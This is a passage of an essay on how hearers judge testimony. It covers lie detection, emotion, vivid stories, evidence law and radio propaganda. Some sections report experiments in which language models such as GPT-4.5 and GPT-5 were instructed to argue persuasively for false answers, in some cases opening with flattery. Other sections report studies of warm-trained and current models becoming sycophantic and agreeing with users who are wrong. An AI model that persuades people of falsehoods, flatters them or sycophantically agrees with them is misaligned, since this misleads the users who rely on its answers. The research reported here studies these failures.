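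Sperber and colleagues had already suggested that speakers are honest partly because hearers are vigilant. Michaelian rejects this, but his evidence about whether hearers detect lies as they are told cannot settle the point, because liars also have to worry about being found out later. Michaelian also considers only honesty, not competence. Hearers who are poor at recognising liars could still be quite good at recognising people who don't know what they are talking about.

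Vigilance also seems to fail in some groups even on matters important to their members. In *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, a post for Cognition and Culture, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes believers who do not welcome dissenters and are reluctant to speak even to a neutral observer. He considers vigilance normal and such cases lapses that need explaining.

### What the usual signs of credibility are worth

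*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

The impression that a speaker is honest therefore has a likelihood ratio of 61/53, or about 1.15. It raises the chance that her statement is honest from 50% to about 53.5%. The impression that she is lying raises the chance of a lie from 50% to 55%.

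Such a weak filter helps even less among honest people. Suppose that 95% of the statements a woman hears are true. If she believes all of them, 95% of her new beliefs will be true. If she believes only people who seem honest, the share rises to 95.6%, but she also rejects 39% of the true statements. Michaelian is therefore right, at least about demeanour, that hearers end up with true beliefs almost entirely because speakers usually tell the truth.

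Bond and DePaulo nevertheless describe the ability to detect lies as nontrivial. Its effect size is at about the 60th percentile of those in social psychology's meta-analyses, but an effect can be respectable for the field and still be nearly useless to a juror. No one has a special gift for it either. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, reports that when Bond and DePaulo later looked at individuals, the best score was about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guesser would have reached. Experienced judges did no better than beginners.

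People often look for the wrong signs of lying. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Michaelian cites a survey in 75 countries in which 64% of respondents said so. Michaelian also cites a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij of 46 studies that tested for the effect. Liars looked away more often than truth-tellers in five studies, truth-tellers looked away more often in six, and the other 35 found no relationship. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond report that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). An honest but awkward speaker is therefore likely to look like a liar, and a fluent liar is less likely to be suspected.

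There are not many right signs to look for, however. On Vrij's evidence, liars differ slightly in the pitch of their voices and in some of their movements, and their statements tend to be shorter and less plausible. A hearer can judge plausibility without watching the speaker at all. (One objection is that most experiments use videos of strangers, and that people might do better with those they know. Vrij answers that studies of people in close relationships contradict this.)

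People judge trustworthiness from faces even faster. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people saw photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and rated how trustworthy each person was. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, slightly higher than the figure for attractiveness. But quick and slow ratings can agree and both be wrong. Michaelian adds that people find baby-faced strangers more trustworthy, for reasons unrelated to honesty.

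Confidence may be slightly better evidence of truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability and rated how sure they were. About half of the answers were wrong, compared with 45% of those given with at least 90% confidence. People were thus roughly 1.2 times as likely to be that confident when they were right as when they were wrong (the likelihood ratio). The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so confidence is presumably a better sign on everyday matters, such as where somebody parked the car.

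Hearers give more weight to advisors whose confidence matches their accuracy, but only when they have some way of knowing how accurate the advisors are. Experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung, which Jones and colleagues summarise, suggest that without that information, hearers come to trust advisors who confidently agree with them. That trust helps hearers who were mostly right to begin with, but makes things worse for those who were mostly wrong.

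Likeability persuades too. After the survey, Jones and colleagues had people discuss some of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, that tried to persuade them of one answer. When the model and the hearer disagreed, the model's odds of success were about 2.5 times as high if its opening message complimented the hearer's intelligence. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. The model used more mathematics and scientific principles when arguing for true answers than for false ones, but they report no such difference for flattery. A hearer who warms to an advisor after a compliment has probably learnt nothing about whether the advisor's answer is true.

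A speaker's reputation pools many people's experience of her, so it can be more informative than her face or manner. Sperber and colleagues argue that people who deal with one another repeatedly may lose more in the long run by lying than they gain immediately, so some make honesty a policy and become known for it. Michaelian replies that most people are about equally honest, so reputation can distinguish little beyond the few prolific liars. People differ much more in what they know. Even a deserved reputation has limits. In an example from *Epistemic Vigilance*, Joan is trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Anyone who learns of her reputation secondhand is also relying on further testimony.

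A track record is the sign that Hume had in mind, and even monkeys seem to use it. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop responding to alarm calls from an animal that has repeatedly given false alarms. People rely more on advisors who have been accurate in the past, and can sometimes do so even if nobody tells them the answers. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, participants guessed the dates of historical events using an advisor's estimates. Anyone with a rough idea of the period can tell that an advisor who dates the American constitution to 1450 is wrong, but he might have kept his listeners' trust if he had been allowed to explain himself.

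### Four experiments with advisors who were right always, half the time or never

Jones and colleagues studied advisors who could explain themselves. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, such as whether a helium balloon in an accelerating car moves forwards or backwards. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

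On the first four questions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's original answer on two of the four. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether she switched to its answer.

Experiment 1 had 123 students, who learnt the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had felt unsure about. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learnt the answers. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see only a hint that gave an answer without reasons. The fifth question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, so the advisor always argued for a falsehood on that question. Experiment 4 recruited 386 adults online.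 Some took advice from GPT-5 (August 2025 version), and others from a fellow participant with the same instructions to persuade. All those taking advice got feedback, and their fifth question was one they had felt confident about, whether their answer was right or wrong.

The table shows how often the advisor won agreement on the fifth question.

| Advisor | Feedback | Had always been right | Had been right half the time | Had never been right |
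|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Experiment 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-4.5, Experiment 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-4.5, Experiment 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, Experiment 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Hint only, Experiment 3 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Hint only, Experiment 3 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| GPT-5, Experiment 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Human, Experiment 4 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

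In Experiment 3, students followed the reliable model far more often than the unreliable one only when they learnt the answers. Without feedback, they followed the model that had been wrong all four times slightly more often than the one that had always been right, though that gap could easily be chance. Feedback did not always protect people who were unsure of their own answers. In Experiment 1, 61% of them switched to the answer of a model that had just been wrong four times in a row, when about 40% would have switched by chance.

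The participants began with trust and lost it when they saw mistakes. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 won 83% of the disagreements on the first question, before it had any record, and human advisors won 50%. A perfect record did not raise either figure by a statistically significant amount. People thus started out much as Reid said they should, at least with the AI model, and became Hume's careful hearers only when somebody marked the advisor's answers for them. That seldom happens in ordinary life, where someone who takes advice about a career or a diet may wait years for the result and still can't be sure the advice caused it.

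Even students who got no feedback were harder to persuade when the model was wrong, though. Over the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the model won 81% of disagreements when arguing for a true answer and 48% when arguing for a false one. The students often resisted its mistakes but still trusted it on the next question. In the terms of Sperber and colleagues, they were vigilant towards the content and much less so towards the source. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was a bad advisor.

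Following the advisor with the good record did not make participants right on the fifth question, because the researchers had arranged for the record not to predict whether the next answer would be correct. In Experiment 1, the model with the perfect record won 96% of the time when it argued for a false answer. Accuracy on that question across all participants fell from 51% to 47%. The 67% in Experiment 3 were students who abandoned a correct answer they had been confident in. Outside a laboratory, a good record usually predicts the next answer, but a swindler can make it misleading, as the researchers did, by being right about four small things and then lying about a large one.

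Human advisors gained almost nothing from a good record. Jones and colleagues suggest that this was because many could not explain the answers they were defending, even the correct ones. When arguing for a true answer, people made false statements in 35% of their conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

### Did true claims win more often?

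On the fifth question of Experiment 4, the advisor was equally likely to be right or wrong regardless of its record, so we can calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how often people agreed with true claims relative to false ones. People agreed with human advisors 65% of the time when the claim was true and 33% when it was false, a ratio of about 2.0. They agreed with GPT-5 78% of the time when the claim was true and 63% when it was false, a ratio of about 1.2.

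If a hearer starts at even odds and a human advisor of this kind convinces her of a claim, she should therefore think it about 66% likely to be true. If GPT-5 convinces her, she should think it about 55% likely. If she has heard the advisor out and is still unconvinced, the chance that the claim is true is 34% for the human and 37% for GPT-5. GPT-5 persuaded more often, but most of its extra success was with false claims. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, it would convince hearers of 13 more of the true ones than the human advisors would, and 30 more of the false ones.

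The difference between the two ratios may be due to chance. If truth helped human and AI advisors equally, a gap at least this large would still appear about 27% of the time. GPT-5's advantage with true claims also fell just short of statistical significance, while the human advisors' advantage was clear. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that truth helped the human advisors, but only weak evidence that it helped them more than it helped GPT-5.

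The earlier experiments gave mixed results for GPT-4.5.

| Setting | Wins when arguing for the truth | Wins when arguing for a falsehood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fifth question | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| Experiments 1 and 2, first question | 84% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Experiment 3, first four questions, conversation without feedback | 81% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Experiment 3, first four questions, hint without feedback | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |

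Experiment 1 was designed to test for a truth advantage on the fifth question and found none. The small lead for falsehood there was well within chance. The advantages on earlier questions came from unplanned analyses. In Experiment 3, the advantage was also hard to separate from the advisor's record, since the same model was either always right or always wrong. On that experiment's first question, truth led by only 65% to 59%.

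Jones and colleagues explain much of this by how sure the hearer was at the start. They pooled 677 disagreements between people and a language model in which the model's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The model persuaded the hearer 81% of the time when its claim was true and 71% when it was false, a ratio of about 1.1. These rates differed by about one percentage point among hearers who had been 50% confident in their first answer, and by about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase came from people who had been right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's chance of talking them out of the correct answer fell from 82% to 60%. People who had been wrong gave way almost as readily when they were confident as when they weren't.

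The hearer's own knowledge therefore seems to account for most of the truth advantage with AI advisors. Someone who half remembers why the balloon moves forwards can use that knowledge to question a bad argument. But people mostly seek advice about things they don't know, so they often lack this protection. Conversation also seems to matter, since hints that only stated the answer gave truth no advantage. The weaknesses of a false position may become apparent only when its defender has to give reasons and answer questions.

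The study has other limitations. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the researchers measured their beliefs only immediately after each conversation. The advisors had to defend the answer they were assigned, whereas most people who give advice choose what to recommend. The language models would have given the true answer if asked directly, so they may have argued better for it because it was already their own answer. If so, a model whose own answer was wrong would argue better for the wrong answer.

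A similar problem affects the ratio of 2.0 for human advisors. In half the cases, they had to argue against their own original answer. There they won 74% of the time with true claims but only 26% with false ones, which they had themselves recognised as false. When they argued for their original answer, they won 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false. That ratio of about 1.3 is hardly better than GPT-5's, and the difference between 56% and 43% could be chance. These groups are small, so the figures are rough. But most advisors outside an experiment believe what they say, so the lower ratio is probably the better guide to a conversation with a sincere friend.

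## Do emotion and vivid testimony tell a hearer anything about the truth?

A friend recommending a drug may describe how ill her sister was and how frightened the family were, but she rarely goes through the evidence for the drug. As she talks, the listener begins to feel frightened too. His fear may be evidence about the disease or the drug, or it may only show that she tells the story well.

### When a feeling fits the facts

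According to cognitive theories of emotion, feeling an emotion is at least partly a matter of seeing its object in a certain way. A frightened person sees something as dangerous, an angry person sees an act as unjust, and a person who feels pity sees someone as suffering undeservedly. Aristotle's account of anger as a response to an undeserved slight is an early theory of this kind. An emotion can therefore fit its object, as when a walker fears a venomous adder, or fail to fit it, as when he is equally afraid of a harmless grass snake.

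If feelings can be right or wrong, they can have likelihood ratios. Suppose an experienced nurse feels uneasy about 60% of the patients who will get worse overnight and 10% of those who won't. Her unease has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it is a good reason to call a doctor even if she can't say what is bothering her. A nervous student in his first week might feel uneasy about 60% of both groups, so his unease is no evidence of which patients will get worse. The nurse's feeling is informative because she has seen how hundreds of such nights ended.

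People listening to a speech rarely have that kind of training, and the speaker chooses what they hear. Jurors who believe an orator will be just as angry about a slight he made up as about a real one. Even if the slight was real, their anger gives them no reason to believe in it beyond what he told them. A juror who thinks "he says it happened, and besides, I'm furious" is counting the same testimony twice. A feeling adds evidence only when it draws on other things the hearer knows, as when a woman who was once swindled feels uneasy about a similar sales pitch.

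An emotion can also fit its object but have no bearing on the conclusion. In *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (1992), the philosopher Douglas Walton denied that appeals to pity or fear are fallacies in themselves. He held that whether such an appeal is fallacious depends on what it is meant to support and on the kind of discussion. When a family's house burns down, their suffering is a reason for the neighbours to help, so pity is relevant to whether they should help, but not to whether the electrician caused the fire. The fear that the leaflet aroused was likewise a good reason to look for a treatment, but not to believe in that drug.

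Vivid testimony has a better claim to be evidence, because stories contain facts. A trial report that counts recoveries may omit that one patient recovered but could no longer taste her food, or that another gave up the tablets because they made him too dizzy to drive. One true story can refute the claim that a drug has never harmed anybody. A story can also give a healthy person some idea of what it is like to live with a side effect, which he needs to know before deciding whether the cure is worth it, but he can't learn from it how often the side effect occurs.

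### A hundred true stories

The neighbour was digging his garden by June, which is weak evidence that his drug works. A randomly chosen patient who takes the drug has a 70% chance of recovering if it works as well as it did in the trial described earlier, and a 45% chance if it does nothing. The neighbour's recovery therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a 50% chance that the drug works to 61%.

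But people don't usually hear about a randomly chosen patient. Suppose ten people in the village took the drug and the gossip is about whoever got better. The chance that at least one of them recovers is over 99.9% if the drug works and 99.7% if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is barely above 1, so hearing about a recovery is almost no evidence that the drug works.

Suppose a million people take a drug that seriously injures one in 10,000 of them. A hundred people then have a harrowing story to tell, and every story may be true. They could tell the same stories whether the drug saved 5,000 lives or none, so hearing one doesn't help a listener judge whether the drug does more good than harm. The people it saved are less likely to come forward, because a woman whose heart attack the drug prevented doesn't know she would have had one.

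Stories of injury give some information about how common injury is, but how much depends on how they reached the hearer. Suppose one drug injures 100 patients in a million and a safer one injures one in a million. If someone picks a patient at random and finds that the drug injured him, this evidence favours the more dangerous drug by 100 to 1. A journalist who searches through all million patients for a victim is practically certain to find one if the drug is the dangerous one, and has a 63% chance if it is the safer one, so her story favours the dangerous drug by only about 1.6 to 1. The hearer could be told the same story and feel the same horror in both cases.

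### What stories do to beliefs

Newman thought that concrete cases move people more than abstract conclusions do. For beliefs, this seems to depend on when the effect is measured. Statistics move people's beliefs more than stories do at first, according to the summary of the experiments in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024). But after a day, the average effect of a statistic had faded by 73% and that of a story by only 32%.

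If a statistic shifts someone's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story shifts it by 10, the statistic's effect will fall to 5.4 points by the next day and the story's to 6.8. A statistic therefore has to start out about two and a half times as strong as a story to have the larger effect a day later. The 2022 version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* attributes the difference mainly to interference. Stories are more distinct than statistics from the other things people have to remember, so people mix them up less. Giving participants a context to associate with a statistic helped them recall it.

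Stories stay in memory this way whether they are typical or rare. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the same economists point out that if unrepresentative stories strongly affect beliefs, they can cause lasting misperceptions. Someone who read both the drug's safety figures and one victim's story on Monday may well remember only the story by Friday.

Stories can also move beliefs when people know that they carry no information. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to guess what share of analysts' evaluations were positive for each of four invented companies, and paid them for accuracy. For each company, participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a matching short story, and then learnt whether it was about that company or a different one. A recommendation about a different company has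 a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have changed anyone's guess. Such recommendations still moved guesses by about 1 percentage point when shown alone and by 4.2 points when shown with a story.

For comparison, a recommendation that really was about the company should move an ideal reasoner by about 17 points, so the irrelevant story had about a quarter of the effect that a relevant recommendation ought to have. Telling people in advance that the information was irrelevant made no difference. Replacing the glowing or damning stories with neutral ones removed the extra effect, which suggests that it came from how good or bad the company sounded, not from the amount of detail. People were also more confident after the false stories, although their guesses were further from the truth. About a third of the effect appeared among people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

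Outside the laboratory, stories tend to persuade people more than statistics do on the subjects they care about most. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers comparing anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when emotional engagement was high, for instance when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the hearer was personally affected. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low. A person may therefore ignore statistics when choosing her own cancer treatment, even if she weighs them properly when reading about somebody else's pension.

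These comparisons measure how persuasive each kind of evidence is but don't test whether people end up with accurate beliefs. An anecdote about a common danger could make people's beliefs more accurate if they had underestimated the danger. The studies don't provide a likelihood ratio for stories, and the selection examples suggest that no single ratio would apply to all stories.

### The one child and the many

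A famous finding about emotion and numbers has held up poorly. Charities have long put a single child on their posters, and psychologists thought this should work because one identified victim arouses more feeling, and so attracts more donations, than a larger number described by statistics. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) noted that this is hard to demonstrate, since identifying a victim usually means giving information about her, and donors may be responding to that information. They reported that people cared more even when the researchers had only determined who the victim was and told donors nothing about her.

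If that is right, donors respond to something that has no bearing on how much good their money will do. The best-known study of the effect, by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic in 2007, also examined how deliberate thought affects donations. FORRT's register of replications, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Maier and colleagues, and classes it as a failure. Identification explained essentially none of the variation in their results, and the margin of error allows for at most about 0.3%.

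A second replication, *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024), repeated a different study with 2,003 people. It found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*.

The earlier evidence was already weak. Gilad Feldman, who worked on both replications, describes a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects that found an average correlation of 0.05. The largest study he mentions had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004. When Maier and colleagues corrected the pooled results for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the average fell to 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

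So identifying a person in need probably doesn't, by itself, make donors' feelings override arithmetic, although it is the standard example of this in charitable giving. This doesn't contradict Freling and colleagues' result, because an anecdote contains much more than a name. A long account of one child's illness may still move donors, and some of the details that move them may be relevant to how much she needs help.

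### Feeling and false news

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, tested the connection between emotion and accuracy more directly. In their first study, 409 Americans rated how strongly they were feeling each of 20 emotions, then judged the accuracy of 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. Ten were true and came from mainstream outlets, and ten were fabrications that a fact-checking site had exposed.

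People who reported stronger emotions generally believed more of the false headlines, and it made little difference whether the emotions were pleasant or unpleasant. On average, those with the least negative emotion rated the false headlines 0.50 points above the bottom of the scale, and those with the most rated them 1.45 points above it. Belief in the true headlines hardly changed, so emotional participants were worse at telling true from false rather than just readier to believe everything. The main exceptions were states such as feeling interested or attentive, which are closer to concentration than to emotion.

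The participants rated their mood before they saw any headlines, so these feelings weren't a response to the news. Irritation about something else is, unsurprisingly, a poor guide to whether a headline is true. People who tend to report strong feelings may differ from others in ways that also affect their judgement.

The second study, by Martel and colleagues, addresses the question more directly. In four experiments with 3,884 people, they told some participants to rely on emotion, told others to rely on reason, and gave the rest neither instruction. Relying on emotion led people to believe more false headlines than either of the other groups did, but not more true ones. If a reader accepted 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, and relying on emotion made her accept 40% of the false ones, her likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5.

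This is the best evidence here that following one's feelings makes judgement worse, though the choice of headlines limits how far it generalises. Fabricated stories tend to reach a fact-checker after many people have shared them, and emotional appeal is one reason people share them. Feelings may be more reliable when nobody has designed the material to arouse them, as with the nurse and her patients.

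### What courts keep from juries

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as the O'Connor Institute's *Old Chief v. United States* summarises it, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. Probative value is roughly how far the evidence ought to move a rational juror. Unfair prejudice is its tendency to push jurors towards a verdict for an improper reason, such as anger at the defendant. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, judges admit most doubtful evidence.

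The leading case began with a fight in which someone fired a gun. Johnny Lynn Old Chief, who had an earlier conviction for an assault that caused serious injury, was charged under a law that forbids convicted felons to possess firearms. He offered to admit that he had a conviction of the relevant kind so that the jury wouldn't hear what it was for, but the prosecutor refused. The trial judge let the jury see the full record, which Patterson (1998), in *Old Chief v. United States*, describes as serving only to prove that the conviction existed. The Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Souter (1997), *Old Chief v. U.S.*, that the judge had abused his discretion.

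The name of the crime added nothing to the defendant's admission on the only point it was meant to prove, but it gave the jury a reason to think of him as a violent man, and perhaps to convict him for that. The decision is narrow, however. The Court also affirmed that prosecutors may generally prove a case with a full account of events and don't have to accept bare admissions instead, so the jury still hears the story in most trials. The legal scholar Robinson argued in the *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal* that the meaning of "unfair prejudice" remained uncertain even after the decision.

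A defendant's earlier crimes are often relevant, since people who have committed one assault may be more likely than others to commit another. Courts still exclude such evidence when its only purpose is to show bad character. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, quoted a 1948 Supreme Court decision to explain that judges had learnt from experience that this evidence tends to "weigh too much with the jury".

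Unlike the leaflet, this evidence has some value, and the worry is that jurors exaggerate it. Suppose that the chance of guilt is 50% on the other evidence, and that an earlier assault has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Jurors who hear about the assault should move to 60%. If they treat the ratio as 10, they will move to 91%, and they would have been more accurate if they had never heard about it. But if they treat it as 2, they will move to 67%, which is closer to 60% than 50% is. Excluding the evidence therefore makes verdicts more accurate only if jurors exaggerate its value a good deal. The common-law judges relied on their impression that jurors do, and Musolff and colleagues' experiment gives that impression some support, since participants couldn't fully disregard a story even when they knew it was irrelevant.

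### Do warmer language models make more mistakes?

A speaker can also stir emotion by sounding sympathetic, whatever they are saying. Companies now train language models to sound friendly. Researchers can change a model's tone and count its errors, which is hard to do with a person.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer, the most capable of which was OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content, and trained the models further on the results. They then tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11.9 points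 when the user mentioned feeling sad. They were also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed more often with users who were wrong. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions performed about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage.

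Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on about ten times as many conversations from the same source, in several versions. The models deteriorated about as much when the tone of the replies was left unaltered as when the replies were warm. For example, a DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 55% after training on the unaltered replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones. The researchers conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

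That explanation doesn't account for Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models, which had the same kind of training and didn't get worse. The larger set of conversations may have done more damage by itself, hiding any that warmth added. When Shi and colleagues instead used training examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses disappeared, but one remained. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm versions of all three models scored 9 to 23 points below the originals. Versions that were warm only where the subject called for it did better in every case. Warmth therefore seems to reduce honesty somewhat, though the effect is smaller and less general than the first study suggested.

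Newer models have a related problem. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran conversations between eight current models and a simulated user who pressed for agreement, and had another model judge the transcripts. They counted sycophancy separately from coldness, which included ignoring or misrepresenting feelings the user had described. The table gives failure rates for two of the models under three sets of instructions.

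| Model | Instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Be accurate and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Asking for both warmth and less sycophancy removed more than half of the sycophancy in these two models without making them colder, so a model can be kind to a user without agreeing with him. The two goals still conflicted somewhat, since the instructions that ignored warmth produced the least sycophancy. The researchers wrote the combined instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

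A warm tone may mislead people even if the model's answers stay the same. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was either warm or neutral. They made the chatbot answer three of the questions wrong, and participants could look up the answers elsewhere. Warmth significantly increased agreement with the chatbot only when it was wrong. The researchers think people were less certain in those cases and so easier to sway. If so, a warm tone would persuade people most when they have the least to check an answer against. In ordinary use, chatbots are wrong much less than half the time on questions like these, so a warm tone would mislead people less often than it did in the experiment.

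## Has mass persuasion moved people to harm as readily as to good?

Laboratory experiments on persuasion usually last less than an hour and seldom measure more than opinions about a headline or an invented company. In Rwanda in 1994, a radio station urged its listeners for three months to kill their neighbours. The effect of such a campaign is hard to measure because people choose what they listen to. Those who tune in to a station that promotes hatred may already hate, so they could be more violent than other people even if the broadcasts had no effect.

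Researchers get round this by finding cases where exposure depended on something unrelated to people's views. Suppose two villages are at the same altitude and equally far from a transmitter, but a hill blocks the signal to one of them. Across hundreds of such villages, those with and without reception should be otherwise alike, so if they behave differently, the radio is the likely cause. The hills serve the same purpose as random assignment in a drug trial, provided they don't affect behaviour other than by blocking the signal.

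### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Hutu extremists founded the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993, and it soon became the most popular in Rwanda. After the president was assassinated in April 1994, its broadcasters called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority, about a tenth of the population. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians murdered at least 500,000 Tutsis before a rebel army stopped them in July.

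In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used topographic maps and radio engineers' software to predict what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM. He adjusted for each village's altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter, and compared villages only within the same commune, a local district. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from hills that happened to block the signal. He measured violence by how many people village courts later prosecuted.

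In villages where radio reception was one standard deviation better, 12–13% more people were prosecuted. Militia violence also rose when neighbouring villages could hear the station, presumably because militiamen who had heard it went out and recruited others. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, and for 29% of participation in militia violence. About three-quarters of that 29% came from the effect on neighbouring villages.

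Two checks make it less likely that something else produced these results. First, reception of Radio Rwanda, a state station with much less extreme broadcasts, had no detectable link with prosecutions, so access to radio was not enough by itself. Second, a separate household survey measured child deaths instead of prosecutions, which might reflect how keen villagers were on justice rather than how much violence they had seen. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, and the link held only for families who had lived there during the genocide.

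The political scientist Scott Straus questioned the popular image of killers in the Rwandan genocide with a machete in one hand and a radio in the other. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* reports a survey of 210 perpetrators in Rwandan prisons. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most said that a local official or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus adds that the killing reached areas that the radio station RTLM probably didn't, and that most of it happened in April, whereas most of the recorded calls to violence came after mid-May. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed are known to come from the first month. He concluded that the effect of radio was "marginal but real". *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*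 (2019), a reprint of his fuller article on the subject, reaches much the same conclusion.

The two accounts are closer than they look. If radio explains 10% of participation, 90% has other causes. Without the effect on neighbouring villages, radio accounts for about 7% of participants in Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates, fewer than the 15% who told Straus that radio had led them to join. A man recruited by militiamen from the next village could also truthfully say that radio had nothing to do with his joining, even if the militiamen had come because of a broadcast.

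In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) argues that reception at home is a poor measure of listening, because Rwandans also heard the radio in bars, at work and at the market. One militiaman spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell people the news. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested how well Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model could predict which of two villages had seen more violence. The model was right about 64% of the time, whether or not it included radio reception. He also cites Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no link between RTLM coverage and killing.

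These objections have limited force. If the maps' errors about who was listening are random, the estimated effect will usually be too small, so better data might well show a larger one. An influence that adds 12% to a village's total will hardly help to rank villages if other causes make their totals differ by much more. The method depends on chance differences between neighbouring villages, which are lost when whole communes are compared. Danning's test does suggest that radio was a small part of why some villages were more violent than others, but Straus would agree with that.

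### Father Coughlin turns against Roosevelt

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, had about 30 million weekly radio listeners in the United States in the 1930s. In 1933 he told them that the country's choice was "Roosevelt or ruin", but by the 1936 presidential election he was campaigning against Roosevelt. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, compared similar counties where the terrain made his broadcasts easier or harder to receive. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's vote share was about 2.4 percentage points lower.

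That is the effect on all voters, most of whom weren't regular listeners. To find the effect on listeners, Wang calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of Roosevelt's potential voters in the audience whom Coughlin turned against him. Polling data suggested that the stronger signal raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points. Wang also estimated that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote if nobody had heard Coughlin. Among 1,000 voters, then, the stronger signal added 121 listeners, of whom about 86 would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt, and it cost him 24 votes:

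persuasion rate = 24 / 86 ≈ 28%

The American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), an interview with Wang, compares this with about 11% for Fox News and between 6% and 20% for news media in other studies. Wang says that Coughlin persuaded over a quarter of his listeners, but the 28% applies only to listeners who would otherwise have backed Roosevelt. Among all his listeners, the share persuaded was about 20%.

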